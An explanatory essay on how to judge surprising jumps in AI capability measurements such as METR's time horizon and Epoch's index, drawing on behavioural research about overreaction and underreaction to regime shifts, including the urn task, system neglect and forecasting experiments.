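# Overreaction and underreaction to apparent discontinuities in AI capabilities

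## What counts as a discontinuity and as misjudging one

An apparent discontinuity in AI capabilities is a test result so far above or below the trend of earlier results that observers have to ask whether the pace of progress has changed. Sometimes it has, and sometimes the result comes from chance variation or a measurement error. People overreact or underreact when they read too much or too little into such a result, and judging that they have done so requires a standard for how strong the evidence was.

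In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, estimated the model's "time horizon" at about 12 hours, meaning that it had about a 50% chance of finishing a software task that takes a human expert that long. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had come out two and a half months earlier with a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the long-run pace as a little under two doublings a year, which would have raised the horizon to six or seven hours. The new estimate was nearly double that. But METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result was consistent with both the old trend and much faster progress. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it,"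 and traces much of the impression of accelerating progress in those months to METR's chart.

The jump does not appear on another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale. In Epoch's September 2026 data, Opus 4.6 scores 155.0, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro from two months earlier. That is about two points below the value for Opus 4.6's release date on the trend line that Epoch later fitted.

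### Four kinds of apparent discontinuity

A regime is a stable process that generates results, such as a steady rate of capability growth, and a regime shift is a lasting change in that process. The shift can be a level shift, in which capability jumps once and then grows at the old rate, or a slope change, in which the growth rate itself changes. A surprising score can also occur without a regime shift. A temporary spike is an unusual result from the old regime, which may occur because the model's strengths happened to suit the tasks in the test. A measurement artifact is a score that misstates what the model can do, for example because of a scoring error or a change in the test or in the statistics used to calculate the score.

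The scores below are invented. Under the old regime, each release scores three points higher than the last. In every row except the top one, release 5 scores 118, compared with 112 on the trend line.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, no surprise | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 112 | 115 | 118 | 121 |
| Level shift | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 118 | 121 | 124 | 127 |
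| Slope change | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 118 | 127 | 136 | 145 |
| Temporary spike | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 118 | 115 | 118 | 121 |
| Measurement artifact | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 118, later corrected to 112 | 115 | 118 | 121 |

At release 5 the four surprising rows are identical, so the scores alone can't distinguish them. Release 6 begins to separate them, but only if the scores are accurate to within a few points, and often they aren't. The level shift and the slope change differ by six points at release 6. By comparison, Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which set the record on Epoch's index in June 2026, is 6.5 points wide (159.3 to 165.8). The spike and the artifact still look the same until somebody audits the test.

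Charts that plot only record-setting models can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes this approach as the default in earlier analyses by Epoch AI and METR. In the spike row, releases 6 and 7 set no record, so such a chart would show a jump followed by a stall, even though the underlying process never changed.

Real cases are messier than the table. According to Epoch's analysis, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought both a one-off jump and a steeper slope when they arrived in late 2024. An artifact can also distort a whole trend rather than a single point. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake in the statistical model behind its time horizons. Fixing it cut the figures for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for older models less, so the error had made the trend look steeper than it was.

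### Jumps across scale and jumps across time

People also use "discontinuity" for jumps on two different graphs. One plots capability against model size or training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training). A jump on that graph means that a larger model can do something a smaller one cannot, which is the subject of the literature on emergent abilities. The other plots capability against date, and a jump there means that this year's best model is far above trend.

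A jump in capability with scale does not imply a jump over time. Suppose that models below a certain size always fail at some task and models above it always succeed. Measured progress over time then depends on when developers cross that size and how much the task counts toward the overall score. If forty skills each appear abruptly at a different size, and developers scale up steadily, the average score rises in small steps and looks smooth overall.

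A sudden jump between models also doesn't show that the underlying trend has a threshold. If performance rises smoothly by ten points for every tenfold increase in compute, and one developer uses a hundred times as much compute as anyone had before, its next model will score 20 points higher than the previous best.

### Benchmarks, saturation and the ECI

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, usually as a percentage. It saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Epoch AI says this usually takes one to three years. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was among the hardest benchmarks examined in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model now scores 98% on it.

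Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the ECI. Its core is one line:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is larger when the benchmark's tasks are closer together in difficulty, and a larger α means scores rise faster once a model's capability nears the benchmark's difficulty. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

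A single benchmark cannot show a long trend because of the S-shape. If α is 1, D is 0 and capability rises from −4 to 4 in equal steps of two, the scores are roughly 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Capability grows at a constant rate, but the scores rise slowly at first, jump by 38 points twice and then level off. Somebody who followed only that benchmark could wrongly announce a breakthrough and later a slowdown. Further out on the curve, differences in capability disappear from the scores. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's original GPT and the substantially more capable GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath.

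The remedy is to link benchmarks through models tested on several of them. Ho and colleagues used least squares to fit C, D and α to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit uses neither dates nor training compute, so any bend in the resulting trend over time is at least not built in by assumption. Only differences on the scale are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every C and every D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and it scores only models with at least four benchmark results. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

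The index has weaknesses that affect how a jump is judged. Epoch fits all the data jointly, so new results can shift the scores of old models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the September 2026 data and 162 in Lee's later comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A single number also hides differences between domains. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Whether a model is "far above trend" can therefore depend on which score is plotted. High scores also don't guarantee good performance at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual Epoch work tasks, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

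### The time horizon

METR's measure uses a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a skilled human. METR estimates this time for each task in its suite, mostly by timing people, and has each model attempt the tasks. It then fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, as described in the critical essay *How to game the METR plot*. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

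The suite has few very long tasks, and a frontier model's result now depends on them. METR (2026) called even its expanded suite nearly saturated in its February progress report. Error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, according to a January note from METR (2026), but for Claude Opus 4.5's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes they already ranged from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR adds in the note that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

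METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizons on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A single surprising horizon is therefore much weaker evidence of a discontinuity than a sustained change in the doubling time.

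Equal steps on the chart may also not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. The refit showed that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains, and a modest gain in ability can produce a dramatic jump in a model's horizon across the flat stretch. The growth can still be real. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR in November, judged that these capabilities were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

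### Overreaction, underreaction and hindsight

Bayes' rule gives the standard for how far a score should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, where a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19:

odds of a change after the score = odds before the score × diagnosticity

In symbols, with R for "the regime has changed", N for "it has not" and x for the score:

P(R | x) / P(N | x) = (P(R) / P(N)) × (P(x | R) / P(x | N))

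Diagnosticity, the last fraction, is how much more likely the score is if the regime has changed than if it has not. In the simplest case, the odds of a change before seeing the score come from the transition probability, which is the chance per period that the regime changes.

Suppose the transition probability is 5%, and a startling score is four times as likely under a new regime as under the old one. The score moves the odds of a new regime from 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17%. A second independent score of the same strength raises the probability to 46%, and a third to 77%. Overreaction means changing a belief by more than this, and underreaction means changing it by less. An observer who goes from 5% to 60% after the first score has overreacted, treating the score as about 28 times as likely under the new regime instead of four times. One who goes from 5% to only 8% has underreacted.

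Overreaction and underreaction describe how much a belief changes, regardless of where it started. A sceptic who moves from 1% to 4% has responded correctly to the same score, even though they still disagree with nearly everyone else. The starting point can also be unreasonable if it ignores how often such changes happen. In experiments on system neglect, the tendency to focus on a signal and give too little weight to its diagnosticity and the transition probability, researchers give subjects both quantities. Nobody knows them for a real AI model, so a claim that someone overreacted to Opus 4.6 depends on assumptions about how noisy METR's estimate was and how rare trend breaks are.

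The later outcome is not a substitute for this comparison. A call is wrong if events contradict it, and unreasonable if the evidence available at the time did not support it. If 17% was the right belief, the regime had changed in about one in six such cases. In those cases the careful observer looks slow and the one who jumped to 60% looks prescient, even though the careful observer judged their shared evidence better.

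On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, but Cotra had raised the figure because recent doublings might have been faster. By 5 March, with Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours and ten months of the year left, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. The January reasoning was explicit and adjusted the trend in the right direction, so the miss alone doesn't show that the reasoning was bad. The "(again)" in the title is more troubling, because repeated misses in the same direction are better evidence about a forecaster's method than a single miss, at least where they don't all stem from one surprise.

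Deciding how to respond is a separate step that can also go wrong. If a precaution costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 20 if the regime has changed, it is worth taking at any probability above 5%. A government that puts the probability at 17% and takes the precaution has not overreacted, even though it thinks a change is unlikely and will usually turn out to have prepared for nothing. If the precaution instead costs 10 units, the threshold rises to 50%, and the same government with the same belief should hold off. Critics therefore can't reliably infer from an expensive response that officials believed a jump had occurred, or from inaction that they dismissed it, because the decision also depended on the costs.

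## How well people detect a change of regime

To show that somebody overreacted, a researcher has to know what the right reaction was, which is rarely possible outside the laboratory. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) give a business example of overreaction and one of underreaction, but warn that such stories need care. Their example of overreaction is Xerox, which moved large resources into X-ray chipmaking in the late 1980s after Japanese manufacturers began to do the same. Years later, the expected shift still hadn't come. Their example of underreaction is the bicycle maker Schwinn, which about a decade earlier took the mountain bike for a fad and lost its dominance of the American market as a result. Both companies were wrong, but nobody knows how strong their evidence was at the time. Massey and Wu therefore built a task in which the strength of the evidence is known.

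### The urn task

In each trial, a computer starts with an urn of mostly red balls. Before drawing each ball, including the first, it may switch to an urn of mostly blue balls, with a transition probability of q. It switches at most once. The subject sees each ball but not the urn it came from, and after every ball states the probability that the switch has happened.

The two urns have mirrored proportions, so if 60% of the balls in the red urn are red, 60% of those in the blue urn are blue. A blue ball is then 60/40 = 1.5 times as likely under the blue regime as under the red one. This ratio is the diagnosticity, d. With urns split 90 to 10, d is 9. The screen shows q and the contents of both urns throughout the trial, so a patient subject could in principle calculate the right answer.

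The odds formula in the previous section covers a single signal. With several balls, the switch may have come before any one of them, and the calculation has to add up the possibilities. After t balls, the odds that the process is in the blue regime (B) and not the red one (R) are

P(B) / P(R) = Σ [q / (1 − q)^(t + 1 − j)] × d^(blue − red), summed over j = 1, …, t

Each term covers the case where the switch came just before ball j. The fraction is the odds of that case against no switch at all, before any colours are seen. In the exponent, "blue" and "red" are the numbers of blue and red balls from ball j onward. Earlier balls are left out because they came from the red urn in either case.

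Suppose the first two balls are both blue, with d = 1.5 and q = .05. If the switch came before the first ball, both balls are evidence for it, and the term is .05/.95² × 1.5² ≈ .125. If it came between the two balls, only the second is evidence, and the term is .05/.95 × 1.5 ≈ .079. The odds are therefore .204 to 1, a probability of about 17%. With d = 9 and q = .20, the same two balls give terms of 25.3 and 2.25, and the probability is about 96.5%. (Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, print 92% for this second case, but that is the value for q = .10.)

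| System | q | d | Right answer after two blue balls | Error of somebody who always answers 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, noisy | .05 | 1.5 | 16.9% | +43.1 points |
| Unstable, noisy | .20 | 1.5 | 51.9% | +8.1 points |
| Stable, precise | .05 | 9 | 83.2% | −23.2 points |
| Unstable, precise | .20 | 9 | 96.5% | −36.5 points |

### The system-neglect hypothesis

Someone who answers 60% in all four rows has considered only the balls. Massey and Wu hypothesize that people lean this way, partly neglecting the system (q and d).

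The idea extends work by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky on how people weigh evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time. People find four heads in five tosses more convincing evidence of a bias towards heads than 32 heads in 60. The longer run is slightly stronger evidence, because the strength depends on the surplus of heads over tails, which is three in the short run and four in the long one. People notice the proportion of heads and easily overlook the number of tosses. Similarly, in the urn task the colours keep changing, while q and d stay constant and are less noticeable.

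System neglect predicts that people will overreact more, or underreact less, in stable systems with noisy signals than in unstable systems with precise ones. It doesn't predict whether people react too much or too little overall. Someone who gave the same answer in every row of the table would be neglecting the system completely, but would underreact in every row if that answer were 10% and overreact in every row if it were 98%.

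### Three experiments

For their first study, Massey and Wu recruited 40 people at the University of Chicago and gave each 18 trials of ten balls. They crossed three values of d (1.5, 3 and 9) with four values of q (.02, .05, .10 and .20) to make 12 conditions, and paid subjects for accuracy. Their measure compares how far a subject moved their previous answer after a blue ball with how far Bayes' rule would have moved that same answer, so an earlier mistake doesn't count a second time.

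The median response was an underreaction in 11 of the 12 conditions. Underreaction was greatest in the most unstable and precise condition, as predicted. Of 48 comparisons between pairs of conditions, 37 went in the predicted direction.

These raw gaps are weaker evidence than they look, because someone who always moved half as far as required would also show the largest gap in points where the required move was largest. In the most unstable and precise condition, the median move was 11.6 points where Bayes' rule required 23.1 (50%), and in the most stable and noisy one it was 2.2 points where the rule required 5.6 (39%). Subjects therefore underreacted proportionally slightly more in the stable, noisy condition.

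Massey and Wu got a better test by fitting a model to the answers. They added two sensitivity parameters to the Bayesian formula. α scales the effect of the transition probability, q, and β is an exponent on the diagnosticity, d. Both equal 1 for a perfect Bayesian, and a subject who was merely timid would have the same low values in every condition. Instead, the estimates of α fell from 1.69 to 1.16, .71 and .50 as q rose from .02 to .20, and those of β fell from 1.78 to .95 and .78 as d rose from 1.5 to 9. A ball that should have multiplied the odds by 1.5 multiplied them by about 2.1, and one that should have multiplied them by 9 multiplied them by about 5.6. Massey and Wu call the estimates much closer to complete neglect than to Bayesian updating. This seems a little strong, because a sixfold difference in diagnosticity still had nearly a threefold effect, and under complete neglect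 it would have had none.

Random slips could still explain part of the pattern. When the right answer is close to 100%, nearly all errors are underestimates, and precise, unstable systems produce many such answers. For the second study, Massey and Wu therefore built sequences of six balls so that the right final answer was about the same in very different systems. With d = 1.5 and q = .05, the right answer after three reds followed by three blues is 41%. With d = 4 and q = .15, it is also about 41% after red, red, blue, red, blue, red. Random slips alone should have produced equal errors in both systems. Instead, the 32 subjects gave higher probabilities when the balls seemed to signal a change in a noisy, stable system than when they showed no clear sign of one in a precise, unstable system. Of 27 comparisons between systems, 23 went the predicted way, and 29 of the 32 subjects fitted the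 pattern more often than not.

In the third study, fifty students predicted the colour of the next ball instead of estimating probabilities, and earned 9 cents per correct guess. To earn the most, they should have predicted blue as soon as the blue urn was the more likely source. Subjects first predicted blue when the true probability of a switch averaged 11% in the most stable and noisy system, and 90% in the most unstable and precise one. Predicting blue at 11% is a clear overreaction. The 90% figure overstates the lag, because with d = 9 and q = .20 a single blue ball raises the probability that the next draw comes from the blue urn to at least 75%, so even a perfect Bayesian would have skipped past 50%.

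The overall level of reaction varied from study to study, so this literature gives little support to a general claim that people overreact to change, or that they underreact. In the third study, subjects overreacted on balance, revising their predictions 42% more often than a Bayesian would have. The first study's tally depends on the statistic used. *Understanding Under- and Over-Reaction* (Massey and Wu, 2003), a chapter on the same data, used means instead of medians and reported overreaction in six conditions and underreaction in six. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports overreaction to diagnostic signals in every version of its experiment, and one group of subjects overreacted more when the task was presented as a story than when it involved a plain urn.

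### Why the pattern appears

Twenty years later, Wang, Wu and Wu (2025) ran the task in a brain scanner, with 30 subjects in the main experiment and 60 more in two control experiments. The behavioural pattern recurred. On average, subjects treated a transition probability of .01 as if it were .037 and one of .10 as if it were .065, so a tenfold difference shrank to less than twofold. A subject's sensitivity to the transition probability also did little to predict the same subject's sensitivity to diagnosticity. Consistent with this, activity in a frontoparietal network tracked individual sensitivity to diagnosticity, while activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked individual sensitivity to the transition probability. Somebody who understands how noisy a test is may therefore still misjudge how rare trend breaks are.

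A referee, whose comments appear with the final version of Wang and colleagues' paper, objected that many mechanisms would produce the same behaviour. Subjects might move their answers towards 50%, some might ignore the numbers on the screen, or they might treat each value of q and d as closer to the average of the values they had seen in the experiment. Wang and colleagues replied that Massey and Wu's matched sequences had addressed regression to the mean.

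That reply works against the first suggestion, since shading answers towards 50% has the same effect wherever the right answer is the same, but it doesn't work against the last. A subject who pulled q and d towards their averages would still have read too much into noisy systems in the matched sequences. The 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues provides better evidence, because each participant saw only one system and so had no other values to average with. The pattern persisted, though somewhat more weakly than in 2005. Participants may still have brought a sense of typical noise and rates of change from everyday life. The next section discusses two more rival explanations, the strength of a signal and the complexity of the task.

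### Time series and prices

A chart of AI capabilities looks more like a sales chart than a row of coloured balls. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, in *Demand forecasting behavior*, published in 2011, had people forecast a series that was subject to two kinds of random shock. Temporary shocks, of size n, affected one period only, like the temporary spike in the previous section. Permanent shocks, of size c, moved the level of the series for good, like a level shift. The best forecaster corrects the last forecast by a fixed share of the last error, and the share depends on the ratio W = c²/n²:

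best share = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W))

When a series had no permanent shocks, every error was noise and the right weight on the latest error was zero, but forecasters used .39. When permanent shocks were four times as large as temporary ones, the right weight was .94 and forecasters used .70. So they overreacted to noise in the stable series and underreacted to permanent changes in the unstable one. Biased forecasts also hurt their performance more in stable series than in unstable ones.

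Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) replicated this result in a *Replication Report*, repeating the two conditions online with 135 students in Texas and 139 in Michigan. The weights were .37 and .29 when the correct weight was zero, and .79 at both sites when it was .94. The biases were mostly a little smaller than in the original study, but all four were in the same direction as before and far too large to be due to chance.

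Subjects in the urn task are told the parameters of the process, which is artificial. Kremer and colleagues did not tell their subjects the parameters, as *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (2025) points out. The subjects had to infer from the series itself how noisy and changeable it was, as anyone looking at a benchmark chart must. But the series had no trend that could steepen, so the experiment provides evidence about level shifts and little evidence about slope changes.

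The pattern is more complicated for prices. Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023), in *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts*, tested people in experimental insurance markets and found system neglect in their prices only when the starting probability of a shift was low. They attribute the difference to risk attitudes, which also change when a warning signal arrives. This change amplifies the neglect when the starting probability is low and dampens it when the starting probability is high. In a follow-up, Guha, Seifert and Ulu (2024), in *The Role of Environmental Instability in Detecting and Responding to Signals*, varied the transition probability from 2% to 98%. Underreaction in probability judgments grew worse as the transition probability rose to 50%, and the pattern above 50% was a mirror image. The rule that instability goes with underreaction therefore holds only when the chance of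 a change in any given period is below 50%.

### Does experience help?

Subjects in the 2005 experiments faced a new system in every trial, so they had little chance to get used to any of them. Li and colleagues gave each of 240 students one of the same 12 systems for 20 trials of ten balls. The students had good conditions for learning, since they kept the same system throughout and found out after each trial exactly which urn had produced every ball.

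The students improved only modestly. Over the whole experiment, 43 of 48 comparisons between conditions went in the direction system neglect predicts, and 40 of 48 still did in the last four trials. Average earnings rose somewhat between the first four trials and the last four, but they did not improve significantly overall relative to what a Bayesian would have earned on the same balls. Most of the learning occurred when signals were highly diagnostic (d = 9).

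Li and colleagues trace the difference to the consistency of the feedback. They show that students could come close to Bayes' rule by adding a fixed amount to the probability after a blue ball and adjusting it by another fixed amount after a red one. The best increase after a blue ball is 5 points when d = 1.5 and q = .02, and 58 points when d = 9 and q = .20. Students have to learn the right amount from earlier trials, but in some systems the response that would have earned the most in one trial does badly in the next. Students improved less in those systems because what they learned from each trial depended partly on chance.

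People did better in other experiments. In *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, subjects learned the rate of change from experience and used their estimates of it much as the ideal model requires. In *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, 96 people tracked quantities that changed often, and their estimates correlated with the ideal ones at .96 for magnitudes and .80 for probabilities. These people could still show system neglect, because the correlations don't measure whether they adjust enough when the system itself is different. They also saw many changes in a short time, whereas anyone tracking AI progress has seen a handful at most.

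### From urns to AI models

Observers of AI don't know q or d, which changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose an observer can't tell whether a test is noisy (d = 1.5) or precise (d = 9) and thinks the two equally likely. The chance of drawing a blue ball then averages 75% under the blue regime and 25% under the red one, so the observer should treat a blue draw as though d were 3. Compared with somebody who knows d, this observer will overreact to noisy tests and underreact to precise ones, which is the same pattern as system neglect but involves no error of reasoning.

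The charge of neglect is therefore fair only when people disregard information they could have used. Some of that information is easy to find. METR published a very wide interval alongside its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and anyone who read the estimate as accurate to within a factor of two was ignoring diagnosticity just as the urn subjects did. Observers have no comparable figure for the transition probability and have to estimate it from how often past technologies broke their trends.

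A change of regime is hard to detect when people don't know how noisy a test is, and harder when they also don't know how often the trend breaks. A surprising score could mean that the test is noisier than they thought, in which case they should react less to the next surprise, or that the trend breaks more often than they thought, in which case they should react more. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* addresses this problem, and notes that earlier models typically estimated one of the two while treating the other as known. AI has only a dozen or so important releases a year, which is too little data to separate the two easily.

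A subject in the urn task knows what the new regime would look like, whereas a startling AI score might reflect a level shift, a slope change or a faulty test. In an invented example, the score has a 5% chance under the old trend, a 20% chance if progress has sped up and a 50% chance if the test is faulty. The prior probabilities are 90% for the old trend, 5% for a speed-up and 5% for a faulty test. After the score, the probability of a speed-up is 12.5% and that of a faulty test is 31%. An observer who applied Bayes' rule correctly but considered only the old trend and a speed-up would put the probability of a speed-up at 18%, which is too high.

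Selection is probably the largest difference between the urn task and news about AI. The computer in the urn task draws balls at random and shows every one, whereas AI companies choose which results to publicize and critics choose which failures to pass around. Suppose a given test has a 10% chance of a startling score under the old trend and a 40% chance if progress has sped up. Such a score has a diagnosticity of 4. But a company that runs ten independent tests will have at least one startling score to announce 65% of the time under the old trend and 99% of the time under the new one, so its announcement has a diagnosticity of only about 1.5. A single model's scores are also rarely independent, so five high marks on similar mathematics tests are much weaker evidence than five balls drawn from the urn.

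Distrust is a reasonable response to this, and it can look like underreaction. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that, in every experiment, someone who allows that a signal may be uninformative will update less on surprises than someone who takes the signal at face value. A sceptic whose beliefs barely change after a company's announcement may therefore have judged correctly how informative it was. Observers' own interests can also distort their judgement. Massey and Wu suggest that a business with a stake in the old regime will be slower to accept a change than one that stands to profit from the new regime, though they did not test this.

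The relative prediction carries over best to AI, because Kremer and colleagues found it even though their subjects had to work out the parameters for themselves. It implies that people will distinguish too little between a jump on a noisy measure and an equally large jump on a precise one. METR's error bars have widened so much for the best models that a given jump in the time horizon should now move beliefs less than before. If system neglect holds, forecasters will have reduced their reactions by too little. A researcher could test this against dated forecasts without knowing the right size of any single reaction.

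We can't predict from the experiments whether people will generally overreact or underreact to AI news. The level of reaction varied with the task and even with whether it was measured by means or medians, and nobody has established whether AI is more like a stable system with noisy signals or an unstable one with precise signals. It may resemble both, since a single benchmark score is a noisy signal and a year of results on many tests is a fairly precise one. The same person could then overreact to one release and underreact to the year's accumulated evidence. Share prices and policies are poor places to look for this pattern, because it disappeared from Seifert and colleagues' insurance prices once people already thought a shift likely.

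Long experience of following AI also gives little protection against this bias. Students in Li and colleagues' study received prompt, clear feedback after each of 20 trials and still showed most of the bias at the end. An AI forecaster may wait a year to learn whether a jump was real, and by then the tests have often changed.

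## Other explanations of overreaction and underreaction

System neglect doesn't explain why underreaction dominates in some experiments and overreaction in others. Economists have traced the difference to the strength of the news, the number of possible explanations for it and the kind of question people are answering.

### The strength of the news

People often know whether a piece of news should raise or lower their estimate of something, but not by how much. For example, they may know that a good poll raises a candidate's chances but not how far. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that people in this position roughly guess the strength of the news and, knowing the guess is rough, adjust it towards a middling value, so they react too much to weak news and too little to strong news.

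If S is the true strength of a signal, measured as the natural logarithm of its diagnosticity, the model gives

perceived strength = k × S^β

For a perfect Bayesian, k and β both equal 1. The rougher people's guesses are, the closer β gets to zero. If β were zero, all news would seem equally strong.

In the main experiment, a computer picked one of two decks with equal probability and showed each of 500 participants a card from it. The decks mirrored each other like the urns in Massey and Wu's task. The green deck held mostly spades and the purple deck mostly diamonds. Each deck had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the proportions awkward to calculate. A card's diagnosticity ranged from 1.02 to 20.

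Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong as they were. They overreacted only when the majority suit made up less than 60% of a deck. The switch to underreaction is slightly higher on the fitted curve (k = .88, β = .76), at 64%, or a diagnosticity of about 1.8. Earlier experiments with a single signal of this kind never used a majority below 60%, which helps explain why they mostly found underreaction.

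These results partly match those of Massey and Wu. On the fitted curve, a card with a diagnosticity of 9 has the effect of one with a diagnosticity of 5.0, close to the 5.6 in the urn task. But a card with a diagnosticity of 1.5 has the effect of one with 1.56, compared with 2.1 in the urn task. Shading of this size therefore explains only a small part of the overreaction to noisy signals that Massey and Wu found.

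Augenblick and colleagues also ran a version without explicit odds. They told 500 basketball fans the score, the time left and a team's chance of winning, then asked for a new estimate after each made or missed shot. A basket late in a game is much stronger evidence about who will win than one early on. Fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the weight given by a calculator based on past games, and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of the calculator's weight.

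The account applies only when people know whether the news should raise or lower their estimate. If they don't, they should shade their response towards zero and so underreact. The number of signals matters too. Participants in the card study reacted less to several cards than to a single card of the same total strength, so one startling benchmark score may well move observers more than a year of modest results that add up to the same evidence.

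### The number of possible explanations

The card experiment had only two possible answers. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) varied the number of possible answers from two to eleven. Their 3,856 participants saw how many red and blue balls were in each of several bags. A computer chose a bag, drew a ball from it and showed them the ball. They then gave the probability that each bag was the one chosen.

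People generally underreacted when there were two equally likely bags, but most overreacted when there were three. Both the share who overreacted and the size of the overreaction kept growing as the number of bags rose to eleven. The eleven-bag condition also used a different range of bags, so comparisons among the smaller sets are the least confounded.

Ba and colleagues explain this in two stages. People can't attend to every bag at once, so they focus on the one most representative of what they saw, which after a red ball is the bag with the most red balls. In the fitted model, this is equivalent to counting the ball 1.85 times. People then process the result imprecisely, which pulls their answer towards equal probabilities for all the bags. The fitted answer gives 70% weight to the result of the first stage and 30% to equal probabilities.

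Suppose one bag is 90% red and the other is 10% red. After someone draws a red ball, the right probability for the redder bag is 90%. The first stage raises it to 98%, but the second lowers it to 84%, so the person underreacts. With five bags that are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% red, the right probability for the reddest is 36%. The first stage raises it to 47% and the second lowers it only to 39%, so the person overreacts. The fitted values are averages and don't fit every condition. With two bags that are 70% and 30% red, they imply a slight overreaction, to 73% instead of 70%, although people generally underreacted with two bags.

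The evidence for selective attention is more direct. In a version with five bags, participants had to click on a bag before entering its probability. They were three times as likely to click first on the most representative bag as on any other, and those who clicked on it first overreacted more. When the experimenters hid the contents of each bag until participants clicked on it, participants spread their first clicks evenly and underreacted in every five-bag condition.

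Complexity alone doesn't produce overreaction. In a follow-up, *The Role of Representational and Computational Complexity in Belief Formation*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2025) removed the cues that direct attention and found underreaction in both simple and complex settings, with more in the complex ones. For AI, this suggests that having many possible explanations for a score leads to overreaction only when one stands out as the obvious fit.

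### Inferring and forecasting

The same person can underreact and overreact to the same number, depending on the question they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) told 279 participants about good and bad firms. Monthly share-price growth averaged 100 for good firms and 0 for bad firms, with random variation around both averages. Participants saw one month's growth for a firm. In one part of the experiment, they then gave the probability that the firm was good, and in another, they forecast its growth for the next month.

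The two answers should have been the same number. Someone who thinks a firm has a 40% chance of being good should expect growth of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40. The instructions included this formula, and participants had to pass a comprehension test on it.

| | Underreacted | About right | Overreacted | Average move (right move: 23.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the firm good? | 60.8% | 15.2% | 24.1% | 14.3 |
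| What will growth be next month? | 39.7% | 6.4% | 53.9% | 32.7 |

People often took two shortcuts when forecasting that they rarely took when judging the probability of each type of firm. In 20.3% of forecasts, they answered 100 after good news or 0 after bad news, as if they were certain which type of firm they had. In another 11.9%, they repeated the figure they had just seen. Many people also ignored the news, more often when judging probabilities (29.7%) than when forecasting (21.9%).

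Fan and colleagues suggest that people rely on whichever number most resembles the answer they have to give. Last month's growth resembles a forecast of next month's growth, but not a probability. When the experimenters reworded the question about the firm so that its answer resembled the growth figures, people used the shortcuts more often in answering it, and the gap narrowed.

Difficulty with the arithmetic is a less likely cause. In a separate version, 100 participants made their forecasts with their own probability still on the screen, so they only had to copy it. The gap remained, as the probabilities moved by 10.1 on average and the forecasts by 29.8.

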